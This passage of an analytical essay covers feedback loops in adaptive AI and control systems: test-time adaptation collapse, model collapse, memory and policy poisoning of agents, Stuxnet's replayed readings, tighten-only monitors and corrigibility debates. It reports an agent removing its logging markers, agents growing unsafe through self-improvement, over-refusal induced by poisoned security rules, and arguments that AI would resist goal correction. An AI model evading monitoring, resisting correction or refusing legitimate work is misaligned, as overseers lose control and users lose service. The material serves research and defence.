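So each step moves z further from zero, whatever the true class is. With η = 1, a probability of 0.60 rises to 0.62, 0.65, 0.68 and 0.72 over four steps, while one of 0.40 falls to 0.38, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.28.

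It is surprising that this ever helps. The original explanation was that confident predictions tend to be right, so reinforcing them should improve the model. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by adapting a model only on images it had initially misclassified. Accuracy on other images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when the model adapted on the full set.

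Their explanation is that reducing entropy pulls similar images together in the model's internal representation. Accuracy rises at first, while the clusters stay close to where the training images lie, and falls later as the clusters move away. The clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98% of cases. Someone who judged the loop by how neatly the model separated its inputs would therefore think the model was still improving when its accuracy was falling.

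*Tent*'s early tests were too short to show the second phase. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark, CCC, in which image corruptions blend gradually into one another, as when fog turns to rain, over 7.5 million images per run. They define collapse as doing worse than the unadapted model. Their remedy, RDumb, restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. It uses essentially the same entropy objective as ETA, a method that gives more weight to confident predictions. Comparing the two therefore shows what the resets contribute.

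| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| ETA, no resets | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| RDumb (resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

A reset limits how long errors can build up, and the model still gets the early benefit each time. But it throws away anything useful the model has learned. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule can reset a healthy model too early or a collapsed one too late.

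*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) proposes resetting a model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. The method restores the layers nearest the output first, and restores more layers when the concentration is worse. Added to ROID, a strong adaptation method, it reached 22.2% accuracy on CCC-Hard, compared with 15.4% for periodic resets. In a variant of one CCC-Hard run where each corruption lasted for an unpredictable time, periodic resets did slightly worse than no resets (16.0% against 16.5%), while the new method reached 21.6%.

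Prediction concentration still comes from the model's own predictions, and it could rise just because the camera is pointing at a street full of identical signs. Lim and colleagues found that such false alarms did little harm and that some extra resets even helped. That makes sense when the original model is safe to return to, but resets would help less if its starting weights no longer suited the task.

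Another common safeguard uses two copies of the model. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Typically the teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each step and takes 0.1% from the student. The student's target therefore drifts towards the student itself, like a thermostat whose dial slowly turns towards the current room temperature. After 1,000 steps, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher, and after 5,000 steps, less than 1%.

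*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slow-average teacher delays collapse but doesn't prevent it. With one training objective, the model scored 27.3% on a standard sequence of corrupted images, but only 7.9% when the sequence ran 20 times. With a frozen teacher, it scored 28.8% on the single run and 31.3% over 20. On CCC, it scored 1.6% with the slow-average teacher, 27.2% with the frozen one and 16.8% without adaptation. In another test, an even slower teacher beat the frozen one over 20 repetitions but scored well below it over 100. A short trial could therefore lead a designer to choose the wrong teacher.

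### Language models that reward themselves

Researchers have tried the same idea on language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning for maths, a program compares each answer with the correct one and rewards the model if they match. Without an answer key, the reward can come from the model's confidence or from a majority vote, in which the model answers a question many times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

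In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with such rewards consistently improved and then collapsed. They theorize that these methods strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps when its confidence matches its correctness and harms it otherwise. Training on small datasets avoided collapse, and the approach looked safer for brief training on a specific task. Models trained with self-verification, on tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one, kept improving, though He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

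Confidence seems to be a more fragile reward signal than majority voting. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), one maths-specialised model stayed stable with majority-vote rewards but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for its own certainty. Llama-3.2-3B got worse at maths with either reward, even as the reward rose.

The case for majority voting is stronger than these failures suggest. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training update combines many questions. On five models, they compared the update from majority votes with the update from correct answers and found that the two pointed in the same direction, after allowing for sampling noise. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

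This happened because errors on different questions mostly pointed in different directions and cancelled out. If each reward is independently wrong with probability e, the expected update is 1 − 2e times the correct one. At e = 0.3, it is 40% as large but has the same direction. When Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards but always chose the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, the updates no longer pointed in the correct direction.

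The result holds for single updates, and over a full run, training with correct answers still gave better final results. The result is therefore consistent with the collapses in the other studies. A small shared error could accumulate over hundreds of steps, and Wilson and colleagues expect problems from widespread misconceptions and from questions repeated too often in training.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

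An external error signal doesn't make adaptation safe either. An adaptive controller changes its own gains in response to the error it measures. Around 1980, control theorists proved that several such controllers were stable if the designer had the right form of equation for the plant. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then showed that the controllers could become unstable when that form was only nearly right, in conference papers and in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985).

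In their best-known example, the designer believes that the plant follows dy/dt = −y + 2u, where y is the output and u the command. The real plant also has a fast component, such as a slight lag in a motor, whose effects die away about fifteen times as quickly. The controller needs a feedback gain of about 1 to behave as intended. According to the designer's equation, any positive gain is stable. With the fast component included, stability requires

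31 × 259 > 229 + 458k

which means that the feedback gain k must stay below about 17. A fixed controller with a gain of 1 would be perfectly safe.

The adaptive controller can raise its own gain past the stability limit. Rohrs and colleagues gave it a reference signal that included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second. At that frequency, the real plant responds half a cycle late, so the adaptation rule adjusts the gain in the wrong direction. The gain then grows until the loop becomes unstable.

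Their second example needs only a constant reference and an oscillating disturbance in the measured output. The adaptation rule adds up the product of the error and the output. The disturbance appears in both, so the product includes its square, which is never negative, and the total keeps rising even when there is nothing left to correct. The system can appear to work normally for a long time while its gain drifts towards 17.

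Engineers responded with protections such as stopping adaptation when the error is small, limiting how far parameters can move, or constantly pulling them towards safe values. Some test-time adaptation methods do the last by penalising distance from the original weights. The counterexamples show that a proof about an idealised plant can fail for a real one that differs only slightly, because adaptation searches through settings that a fixed controller would never use.

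### Retraining on data the system has shaped

Deploying a model can also change the plant. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative and study what happens if the bank keeps retraining its model on the results.

Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that appears after the bank deploys it. Repeated retraining chooses the next parameters to minimise the average loss on D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable point if

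ε < γ/β

The constants here are unrelated to the earlier uses of the same letters:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the least effort needed to rearrange one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change.
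- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or its minimum curvature. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters, so a small change in the data can't move the best parameters far.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most ε·β/γ. Retraining therefore converges if people react mildly enough to the model.

One of the paper's examples predicts a yes-or-no outcome for two types of person, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Here μX is the difference that a person's type makes regardless of the prediction, and εθX is the effect of the prediction. Retraining to minimize squared error changes θ to μ + εθ. If μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0, repeated retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching 0.25.

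At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75% for the first type, and the actual rate is 75%. The average squared error would be slightly lower at θ = 0.333 (0.183 against 0.188), even though the model would predict 83% when the true figure was 77%, because stronger predictions make the outcomes more predictable. Neither value of θ is necessarily good for the people concerned. If the outcome is default, the bank's model at θ = 0.25 correctly predicts the first type's default rate, but it has also raised that rate from 70% to 75%.

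Retraining can fail to converge when the conditions don't hold. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example that meets several reasonable-looking conditions, yet retraining alternates forever between parameter values of about −0.55 and 0.55. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems.

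Old measurements made the thermostat less stable, but older training data can help stabilize a model by weakening an overreaction. Suppose people react against the prediction so strongly that each round multiplies the deviation by −1.2. A deviation of 1 then becomes −1.2, 1.44 and −1.73, growing each round. If the model instead trains equally on the last two rounds, the sequence is 1, −1.2, 0.12, 0.65, −0.46, −0.11, and the swings die away.

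### Model collapse

A system can also shape its own training data by writing it. As AI-generated text and images spread online, later models learn from the output of earlier ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed that models trained this way, generation after generation, first lose rare cases and eventually produce a narrow range of output. They called this model collapse. (In test-time adaptation, the same words usually mean that a classifier predicts only a few classes.)

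A bell curve shows the mechanism. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one, estimate their mean and variance, draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with those estimates, and repeat. The standard estimate of variance, which divides by the number of samples, is on average 1% too low. The expected variance therefore falls to 37% of its original value after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first, because a sample of 100 may not contain any and the next estimate is based only on that sample. The mean also drifts, because each generation adds a new sampling error and nothing corrects the earlier ones.

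This experiment throws away the original data at each step. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. They proved that the error of a linear model then stays below a fixed limit, no matter how many generations follow. In their experiments, models that generate text, images and molecular structures also avoided collapse when data accumulated.

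The mean of the bell curve behaves in the same way. Suppose each generation adds a batch the size of the original and the model learns from everything so far. The second batch makes up half of the data, so its sampling error counts for a half. The third counts for a third, and so on. If v is the variance of one batch's sampling error, the total variance is

v·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...)

which never exceeds about 1.64v. If each batch replaces the last, the total after t generations is t·v. The original data act as an anchor, much like the frozen teacher. Unlike the frozen teacher, though, their share of the training data keeps shrinking, and the error stays bounded only because each new batch has less and less influence.

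Even when error stays bounded, it may be disappointingly high. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) studies training sets in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and of lower quality. Even a small share could stop a model from improving as the training set grew, because more data reduces random error but not the bias in the synthetic part. The paper also calls this collapse, although the model doesn't deteriorate from one generation to the next. The two results answer different questions, and a developer would want to know both whether errors grow and how much better the model would be without the synthetic data.

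Both also assume nobody filters the output. A developer who keeps only proofs that a proof checker accepts adds new information with each batch. The result then depends on the checker and on whether the accepted proofs vary enough to prevent the narrowing.

### Systems that change their own tools and objectives

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, extend stability theory to agents that can modify the controller during use. They define five levels of agency. At the first, the controller is fixed. At the second, the agent adapts its parameters and memory, and at the third, it also chooses among tools and strategies. At the fourth, it can rearrange its workflow, and at the fifth, it can change its objectives.

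Their main idea is that all these changes use up one "stability budget". In simplified notation, the system converges if

R > A + G + L + ln(J₁)/T₁ + ln(J₂)/T₂

R is the rate at which deviations would shrink if the agent changed nothing about itself. A, G and L are the penalties for adapting parameters, changing objectives and acting late. J₁ is the largest factor by which a change of strategy can increase the measured deviation, and T₁ is the average time between such changes. J₂ and T₂ are the corresponding values for changes of workflow.

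Suppose R is 1, A is 0.3, L is 0.2, and each change of strategy can double the deviation. If nothing else changes, R − A − L is 0.5, so the agent must average at least ln(2)/0.5, or about 1.4 time units, between changes of strategy. If it adapts twice as fast, A rises to 0.6 and the minimum average rises to about 3.5. The combined system might therefore be unstable even if one team tests the learning component, another tests the component that chooses tools, and both find their own component stable.

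The budget is a sufficient condition, so a system that exceeds it may still be stable. It also rests on strong assumptions. Every configuration must be stable on its own, all must share the same resting point, and the designer must know limits on how fast the agent changes and how much harm each change can do. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such limits are hard to establish for a language model, and they don't model misread instructions. They suggest letting the language model propose changes while a fixed program rejects any that come too fast or fall outside an approved set.

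As printed, the general theorem also has two conditions that can't both hold. It requires a measure of deviation that is positive whenever the agent's parameters or objectives differ from zero, and that shrinks steadily while they are held fixed. But fixed nonzero parameters would keep the measure above zero. The proof seems to work if the measure covers only the plant and the agent's memory, much as a narrower theorem in the paper limits it to the plant. The guarantee would then cover only the plant and the memory, and the agent's objectives might end up anywhere within their permitted range.

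The paper's simulations add little support. In one, a language model proposed a rule for switching between two stable controllers. Eslami and Yu report rapid switching and instability, but the equations they print give a single switch followed by convergence. In the other, staying longer in one workflow made deviations grow more, which suggests that this workflow was already unstable.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would cover only whether deviations shrink, not whether the system stays safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents that improve themselves stay safe. They found loss of safety in all four groups they examined: agents that retrain their own models, accumulate memories, build tools or revise their workflows. A coding agent became much more willing to carry out malicious requests after it had stored records of its earlier work,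 although its weights had not changed. A customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings began to offer refunds nobody had asked for. Agents also created tools with security flaws and later reused them.

These experiments cover particular agents and tests, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is in deployed systems. But the agents became less safe without anyone attacking them or asking them to. A loop that selects only for completed tasks has no way to restore a refusal habit that starts to fade. If refusing also lowers the score, the loop will select against it.

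Adding safety to the score would supply the missing measurement, but an agent that can edit its own code may be able to disable that measurement, as the *Darwin Godel Machine* agent did when it removed its logging markers.

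## Attacks on the correction loop

An attacker can deliberately cause any of the faults that loops suffer by accident. A malicious input to a system that never changes affects only the case being decided, but in a loop it can also change how the system treats later cases. An attacker could target four parts of the fraud filter, which raises its blocking threshold when investigators find too many legitimate payments among the blocked ones.

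| Target | What the attacker influences | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reading | The investigators' verdicts | Fraudsters pass as wronged customers, so the filter seems too strict and lets more through |
| The reference | The rate of false alarms that the bank allows | The loop works correctly towards the attacker's target |
| The adjustment rule | The cases that the filter learns from | The filter learns a false pattern |
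| The recovery action | The events that trigger an emergency block | Honest customers can't pay |

A loop with a sensor bias of b settles at a deviation of −b from its target. An attacker who sets b therefore chooses where the system settles, and the controller's own corrections move it there.

An AI agent's reference is often stored text, which is easier for an attacker to reach than the dial on a thermostat. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA, in which someone with no direct access to an agent's memory sends ordinary queries that lead the agent to store false records, which it later consults when serving other users. The attack succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) lists related attacks that work through the agent's reflections on its experience or the reusable skills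 it derives from it.

### Stuxnet's replayed readings

The best-known attack on a reading is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used the code and the plant's design to reconstruct what Stuxnet's creators intended.

The centrifuges at Natanz broke down often. A protection system isolated the failing ones, but this could raise the gas pressure in those still running. Each group of centrifuges therefore had an ordinary correction loop, made up of a pressure sensor, a set point and an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure was too high.

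An early version of Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them continuously while it made the pressure rise. The plant's control program kept running, but it received the recording, and its commands had no effect. The operators' screens and the alarm software received the same recording. Separate controllers operated the exhaust valves, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers recalibrated those controllers' sensors so that any pressure would look normal.

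The operators and alarms were there to catch failures of the automatic loop, but they relied on the same readings, so they could not check it independently.

According to Langner, the later and more famous version of Stuxnet, which changed the centrifuges' speed, simply suspended the legitimate program and so left the last normal values in the controller's memory. Many accounts nevertheless attribute the replay to this version. The case is good evidence of what the attackers built, but the damage they did is unclear. Nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the problems that inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause.

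Langner points out that staff could have heard the later attack, because it slowed 164 or more centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Hearing is a crude way to measure speed, but the sound doesn't pass through the controller. Defenders should therefore keep at least one measurement that an attacker can't alter by taking over the loop. For an AI agent, this could be the bank's own record of a transfer rather than the agent's report that it made one.

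### Poisoning models that adapt after release

In test-time adaptation, anyone who can submit an input can influence how the model adjusts. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to study this as a security problem. Many adaptive image classifiers rescale their internal values using the average and spread of the current batch of images, so the prediction for one image depends on the others in the batch.

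Suppose a share s of the images in a batch are malicious, and one of the model's internal values differs by d between those images and the rest. The malicious images then shift the batch average of that value by s·d. If s is 5% and d is 20, the average shifts by 1, which changes how the model processes every image in the batch, including those the attacker never touched.

Wu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. In each of 375 trials, they chose one untouched image and a wrong label for it. With 10 malicious images in a batch of 200, six adaptation methods gave the image that wrong label in 93% to 99% of trials. In another test, meant to cause as many errors as possible, 20 malicious images raised the error rate on the rest from 43–48% to 70–79%. A simpler dataset, CIFAR-10-C, was harder to attack, and 10 malicious images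 succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

An operator who watches overall accuracy might not notice the attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the researchers designed 40 malicious images to change one prediction without affecting the others. The attack still worked in more than 75% of trials, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about 2%. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack with the same aim that affects only inputs carrying a chosen trigger.

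One defence is to mix the batch average with the average from the original training data, which the attacker can't change. If the original average has a weight of 60%, the shift of 1 in the example falls to 0.4. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy began to suffer above that weight. Mixing the averages and using only the original values in the last few layers cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images by about half. But an attacker can offset this by using more malicious images.

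These experiments assume an attacker who can see the model's current parameters and the other users' images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that this exaggerates the danger. Their attacker knows only the model's original parameters, can't see anyone else's images and has to share the stream of inputs with honest users. They found adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed" under these limits, although their own attack did more damage than the earlier ones.

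They also identify practices that help, such as averaging the model's parameters over time and restoring some of them at random. These resemble the resets and slowly updated teacher models that designers use to prevent accidental collapse. Ignoring uncertain predictions also helps, but mainly against inputs that make the model uncertain. Su and colleagues therefore designed an attack that makes the model confident of a wrong answer.

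### The case for automatic changes that only tighten

One response is to restrict what the adjustment rule can do. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary propose a monitor for AI agents that can make its own thresholds stricter but never looser. If it runs out of room to tighten, it stops the agent. Their argument has five steps:

1. The monitor judges an agent's safety by comparing measured drift with a threshold. One of its measures is (τ − D)/τ, where D is the drift and τ is the threshold.
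2. Raising the threshold therefore makes the agent look safer even if its behaviour stays the same. If D is 0.08, raising τ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the margin from 20% to 60%.
3. If the monitor can raise its own threshold, an attacker who studies its responses can create the conditions in which it does so.
4. The monitor will then report a healthy margin for an agent that has drifted out of its safe range.
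5. Wrongly blocking an action is the lesser mistake, because a person can still allow it later.

They conclude that automatic changes should only ever add restrictions, and that a person should decide on any relaxation.

The arithmetic in the first two steps is sound. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an attacker can induce the monitor to relax its threshold, and whether that is possible depends on the evidence the monitor uses. If the monitor relaxes its threshold after a quiet week, an attacker can fool it just by waiting. A monitor that requires confirmed outcomes from an independent source would be much harder to fool. The argument therefore supports a ban on relaxation in response to evidence that an attacker can supply, but not a ban on all automatic relaxation.

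Marín and Chaudhary also object to contracts with automatic recovery, because they take recovery to mean loosening a threshold after a violation. The objection wouldn't apply if recovery only meant reminding the agent of its instructions.

The paper has no quantitative evaluation, such as detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other monitors, and its worked examples use assumed numbers. Its main theorem is that the monitor always has a permitted action available, but this holds only because stopping the agent is always permitted. The paper calls the tighten-only rule its "weakest theoretical link", since the argument rules out one kind of attack without limiting how wrong the risk estimates could be under others.

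### How a tighten-only rule can ratchet

Every monitor raises some false alarms. If each false alarm can tighten a threshold and nothing can loosen it, the system becomes more restrictive even when nobody attacks it.

Suppose the pharmacy keeps only the cautious half of the adaptive rule for its delivery forecasts, so that ranges can widen after a miss but never narrow after a hit. With the smaller step size of 0.005, the 23 misses that make the ranges infinitely wide no longer have to be consecutive. Even if deliveries never change, that many misses accumulate in only about 1,750 forecasts on average, after which the forecasts are never wrong but give customers no information.

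Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their monitor can't correct its own excessive restrictions. They also describe a positive feedback loop that would make the problem worse. A monitor with little data about a group of users sets strict thresholds for them. It then blocks more of their actions, records the blocks as anomalies and treats the anomalies as a reason to stay strict. Under a tighten-only rule, someone outside the loop has to break it.

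An attacker can also try to make a system too restrictive. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested this on Self-Evolving Defense (SED), a system that learns security rules from attacks on an agent. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a rule to prevent it, and SED applies the rule to later tasks.

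In their experiment, an agent in a simulated workplace chat followed an instruction in hidden text to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged this harmful, but then tended to learn that membership changes are dangerous, when the right lesson was to ignore such requests from untrusted text. Noor and Jiang compared ten runs that included this episode with ten that did not.

| Measure | Without the episode | With the episode |
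| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate membership requests completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that refused at least one legitimate request | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The original attack still failed in all 60 attempts after the poisoning, so SED would have scored perfectly on a test of security alone. A single episode was enough, and more episodes didn't broaden the rule. Later harmless use raised the completion rate to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

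The size of the effect is uncertain, since a second batch of ten runs completed 52% of the legitimate requests instead of 36%. The study also covers only one defence and five kinds of membership request. The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden text. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not obey it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from with those models.

More direct attacks on SED failed. Forged records of harmful actions did not fool the judge in any of ten cases, because it assessed the agent's actual actions rather than the claims in the text. Ten cases are too few to rule out an attack success rate of one in four. Even without an attack, the judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened, but each mistake could produce another unnecessary rule.

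### Whether human review solves the problem

Marín and Chaudhary address excessive restriction by letting a person approve a relaxation. This can reverse the tightening, but it depends on what the person knows. They note that confirmed outcomes, such as the result of a fraud investigation, arrive hours to months after the decision. Until then, a reviewer may have little evidence except the monitor's own readings. Those readings can be false, as they were at Natanz, where the operators' screens showed a recording.

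Attackers can also target the reviewer's access. Marín and Chaudhary warn about systems in which staff can override restrictions during operation, because an attacker who steals an employee's password can then loosen the defences while they still appear to be on. But their own design needs some kind of override, or nobody could undo a mistake. A bank could make the override safer by requiring two people to approve each change and by keeping it separate from everyday operation, though customers the bank has wrongly blocked would then wait longer.

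They also allow a slower automatic route, which shows how hard it is to do without one. A learning program tries different thresholds and keeps those that give the best results, which may be looser. The program gains 1.5 points for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for missing one. It gains 0.5 for allowing a legitimate action and loses 2 for blocking one. A right decision is therefore worth 2.5 points more than a wrong one in both cases, so the program does best by blocking only actions that are more likely than not to be harmful. This scoring is hard to reconcile with the argument that missing a harmful action is much worse than raising a false alarm.

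The paper's example of biased lending has a similar problem. The monitor detects that it is blocking a growing share of applicants from a minority group and responds by increasing the penalty for false alarms. Marín and Chaudhary call this a restriction, but it would make the program less likely to block people, which looks like a relaxation.

Checking new restrictions before they take effect would leave people less to review. Noor and Jiang built a gate that examines the wording of each proposed rule and tries it on eight legitimate requests of the same kind. If the rule is too broad, the gate has it rewritten and checks that the new version still detects the original attack. This raised the completion rate for legitimate requests from 52% to 88%. Showing the rule-writing model one matched example of legitimate behaviour instead raised it to 82%, and the difference between the two methods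 could be due to chance. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, the matched example did better than the gate (72% against 60%, from a baseline of 44%). Neither method restored full service, partly because agents sometimes refused legitimate requests that the rule allowed.

Such a gate is compatible with a tighten-only policy, because it acts before the restriction exists. For restrictions already in force, a designer could allow automatic relaxation, but only back to a limit that people had approved in advance. An attacker who fooled the monitor could then undo recent tightening but could not loosen the restrictions beyond that limit. This seems a better default for the pharmacy's order enquiries, where a refusal has real drawbacks and a mistake is easy to fix. The case for requiring a person's approval is much stronger for changes to prescriptions.

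## Whether a system would correct its own goals

In most of the loops so far, people set the target and the system failed by missing it. But a system's goals can also be wrong, and then a loop that works perfectly will steer the system toward the wrong thing. Whether the system would help people correct its goals depends on its corrigibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it does and remain in control of it.

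Christiano argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems which start nearly right will move towards right. (In this debate, "wants" and "prefers" describe what a system's choices tend to bring about. They don't imply feelings.)

### The argument and what it needs

Christiano calls his own argument "not at all formal". Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

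1. Developers can build a system that acts on what its overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to be able to correct it.
2. The system doesn't need an exact picture of those wishes. Even a rough picture includes the fact that the overseer would like it to improve.
3. The system therefore helps to find and fix its remaining faults. It also builds successors that follow the overseer's wishes, not its own distorted version of them.
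4. These repairs remove faults faster than growing capability adds new ones.

The fourth premise is mostly implicit. Christiano says that a system will keep correcting gradual changes in its values unless they become large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble leads back to the path, rather than on a balance beam.

The basin exists only if repeated repair shrinks every kind of small fault, including any unwillingness to accept repair. It is wide only if repair also shrinks faults as large as the ones that real training leaves behind. The argument fails if even one kind of fault grows. Suppose a system's errors about its overseer's wishes start at 8 and halve with each new version, while a tendency to resist correction starts at 0.1 and grows by 10% per version. After 10 versions, the errors are below 0.01 and the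 resistance is only 0.26, so the system looks much better. After 50 versions, the resistance is nearly 12. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would have this effect, but he thinks developers can design systems so that the likely errors are the kind that shrink.

Even if a system would correct its goals from a wide range of starting points, it would correct them only toward what its overseer wants. In Menon and colleagues' simulated hospital, a corrigible agent would put insured patients first if the operator told it to. A commenter on Christiano's essay points out a related problem: if two parties ask an AI to enforce a treaty between them, neither can be allowed to correct it. One reply suggests that a court could hold that power, but this leaves open who would design the court.

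### Whether a system would defend its mistakes

The best-known objection is from Omohundro (2008), who argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that unless designers explicitly counteract the tendency, almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification, because they judge any proposed change by their current goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give the standard example in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A machine that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips predicts that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

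Suppose the pharmacy wanted its assistant to give customers useful answers, but the developers train it to close as many enquiries as possible. The assistant closes 100 enquiries a day. With the right goal, it would take more care and close 70. Its current goal therefore gives it a reason to resist correction, because it would close 30 fewer enquiries a day.

This argument is informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize Omohundro's claims, but their model covers only how agents acquire resources. They show, for instance, that an agent loses nothing by taking resources from a region it doesn't care about, as long as it uses no more resources than it gains. The agent's goal is fixed and none of its possible actions can change it, so the model can't show whether an agent would protect its goal.

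Christiano replies that the objection doesn't apply to what he calls act-based agents, which consider their overseer's short-term preferences. One version chooses the action the overseer would rate most highly. An overseer would give a very low rating to blocking a repair, so the agent has no reason to do it. When somebody presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers that, without any calculation about its long-term goals. Omohundro treats agents with preferences about their own goals as an odd exception, but Christiano suspects they will be the typical case.

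His reply covers mistakes about what the overseer wants, but not mistakes in what the system aims at. An assistant that aims to do what the pharmacy wants, and wrongly believes this means closing enquiries quickly, would accept the repair, but one that aims only to close enquiries would not. Until someone proposes the repair, the two might behave identically, like the two houses whose displays showed the same temperatures. Christiano warns about a similar case, in which an agent shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means of serving them. A slight divergence in values would then make the two adversaries.

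The basin therefore depends heavily on the first premise, that training produces an agent that cares about the overseer's wishes for their own sake. Ordinary good behaviour doesn't show that training has done this. Some current agents already fail to take up a new goal, as Qwen3-235B did in Menon and colleagues' trading test, although that test can't show whether the model was defending the old goal or copying its earlier steps.

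### Whether corrigibility would last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Christiano credits with introducing the concept of corrigibility to AI, doubts that a system that has learned to be corrigible would stay corrigible. In Christiano's account of the argument, a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle once it is more intelligent and behave in extreme or unforeseen ways. Yudkowsky concludes that developers shouldn't rely on corrigibility unless it is simple enough for them to formalise and check.

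Christiano answers that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a statement it could reconsider. He also argues that it is easier to judge whether a plan misleads someone than to devise a deceptive plan, so a smarter system should get better at predicting what its overseer would object to. That seems right, but a system could predict an objection without acting on it, which is what worries Yudkowsky. Christiano grants that learned corrigibility can't protect a system against failures of the learning itself.

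Gillen, in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, points out that Yudkowsky's original idea had no basin around corrigibility. Designers would have to give the system a lasting understanding that it may be flawed, and get this right on the first attempt. They could then improve everything else by trial and error. This is hard because the system has to become confident about many things as it learns, without ever becoming fully confident in certain parts of its own reasoning. A person does something similar when they keep to a rule even though they calculate that breaking it would do more good. Gillen thinks this is possible in principle but would be an impressive achievement in a realistic system.

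Max Harms's more recent proposal, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), gives the system only one goal, which is to empower the person in charge without manipulating them. Earlier designs treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that other goal gave the system reasons to resist shutdown. Like Christiano, Harms expects an almost-corrigible system to help people make it more corrigible.

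CAST answers the paperclip example because the system has no separate goal to protect. Gillen objects that CAST also gives up the system's understanding that it may be flawed. When a person and a CAST system design the next version together, the system may prefer a change the person doesn't want. It then has an incentive to let the person make certain mistakes, and only its preference against manipulation restrains it. CAST would then depend on how well the system had learned what counts as manipulation. Developers might train such a system by rewarding it for willingness to shut down or surrender power. But in the summary of an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms says that essentially nobody has tried this, and that there are no benchmarks, training runs or experimental papers.

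### Faults that tests don't reveal

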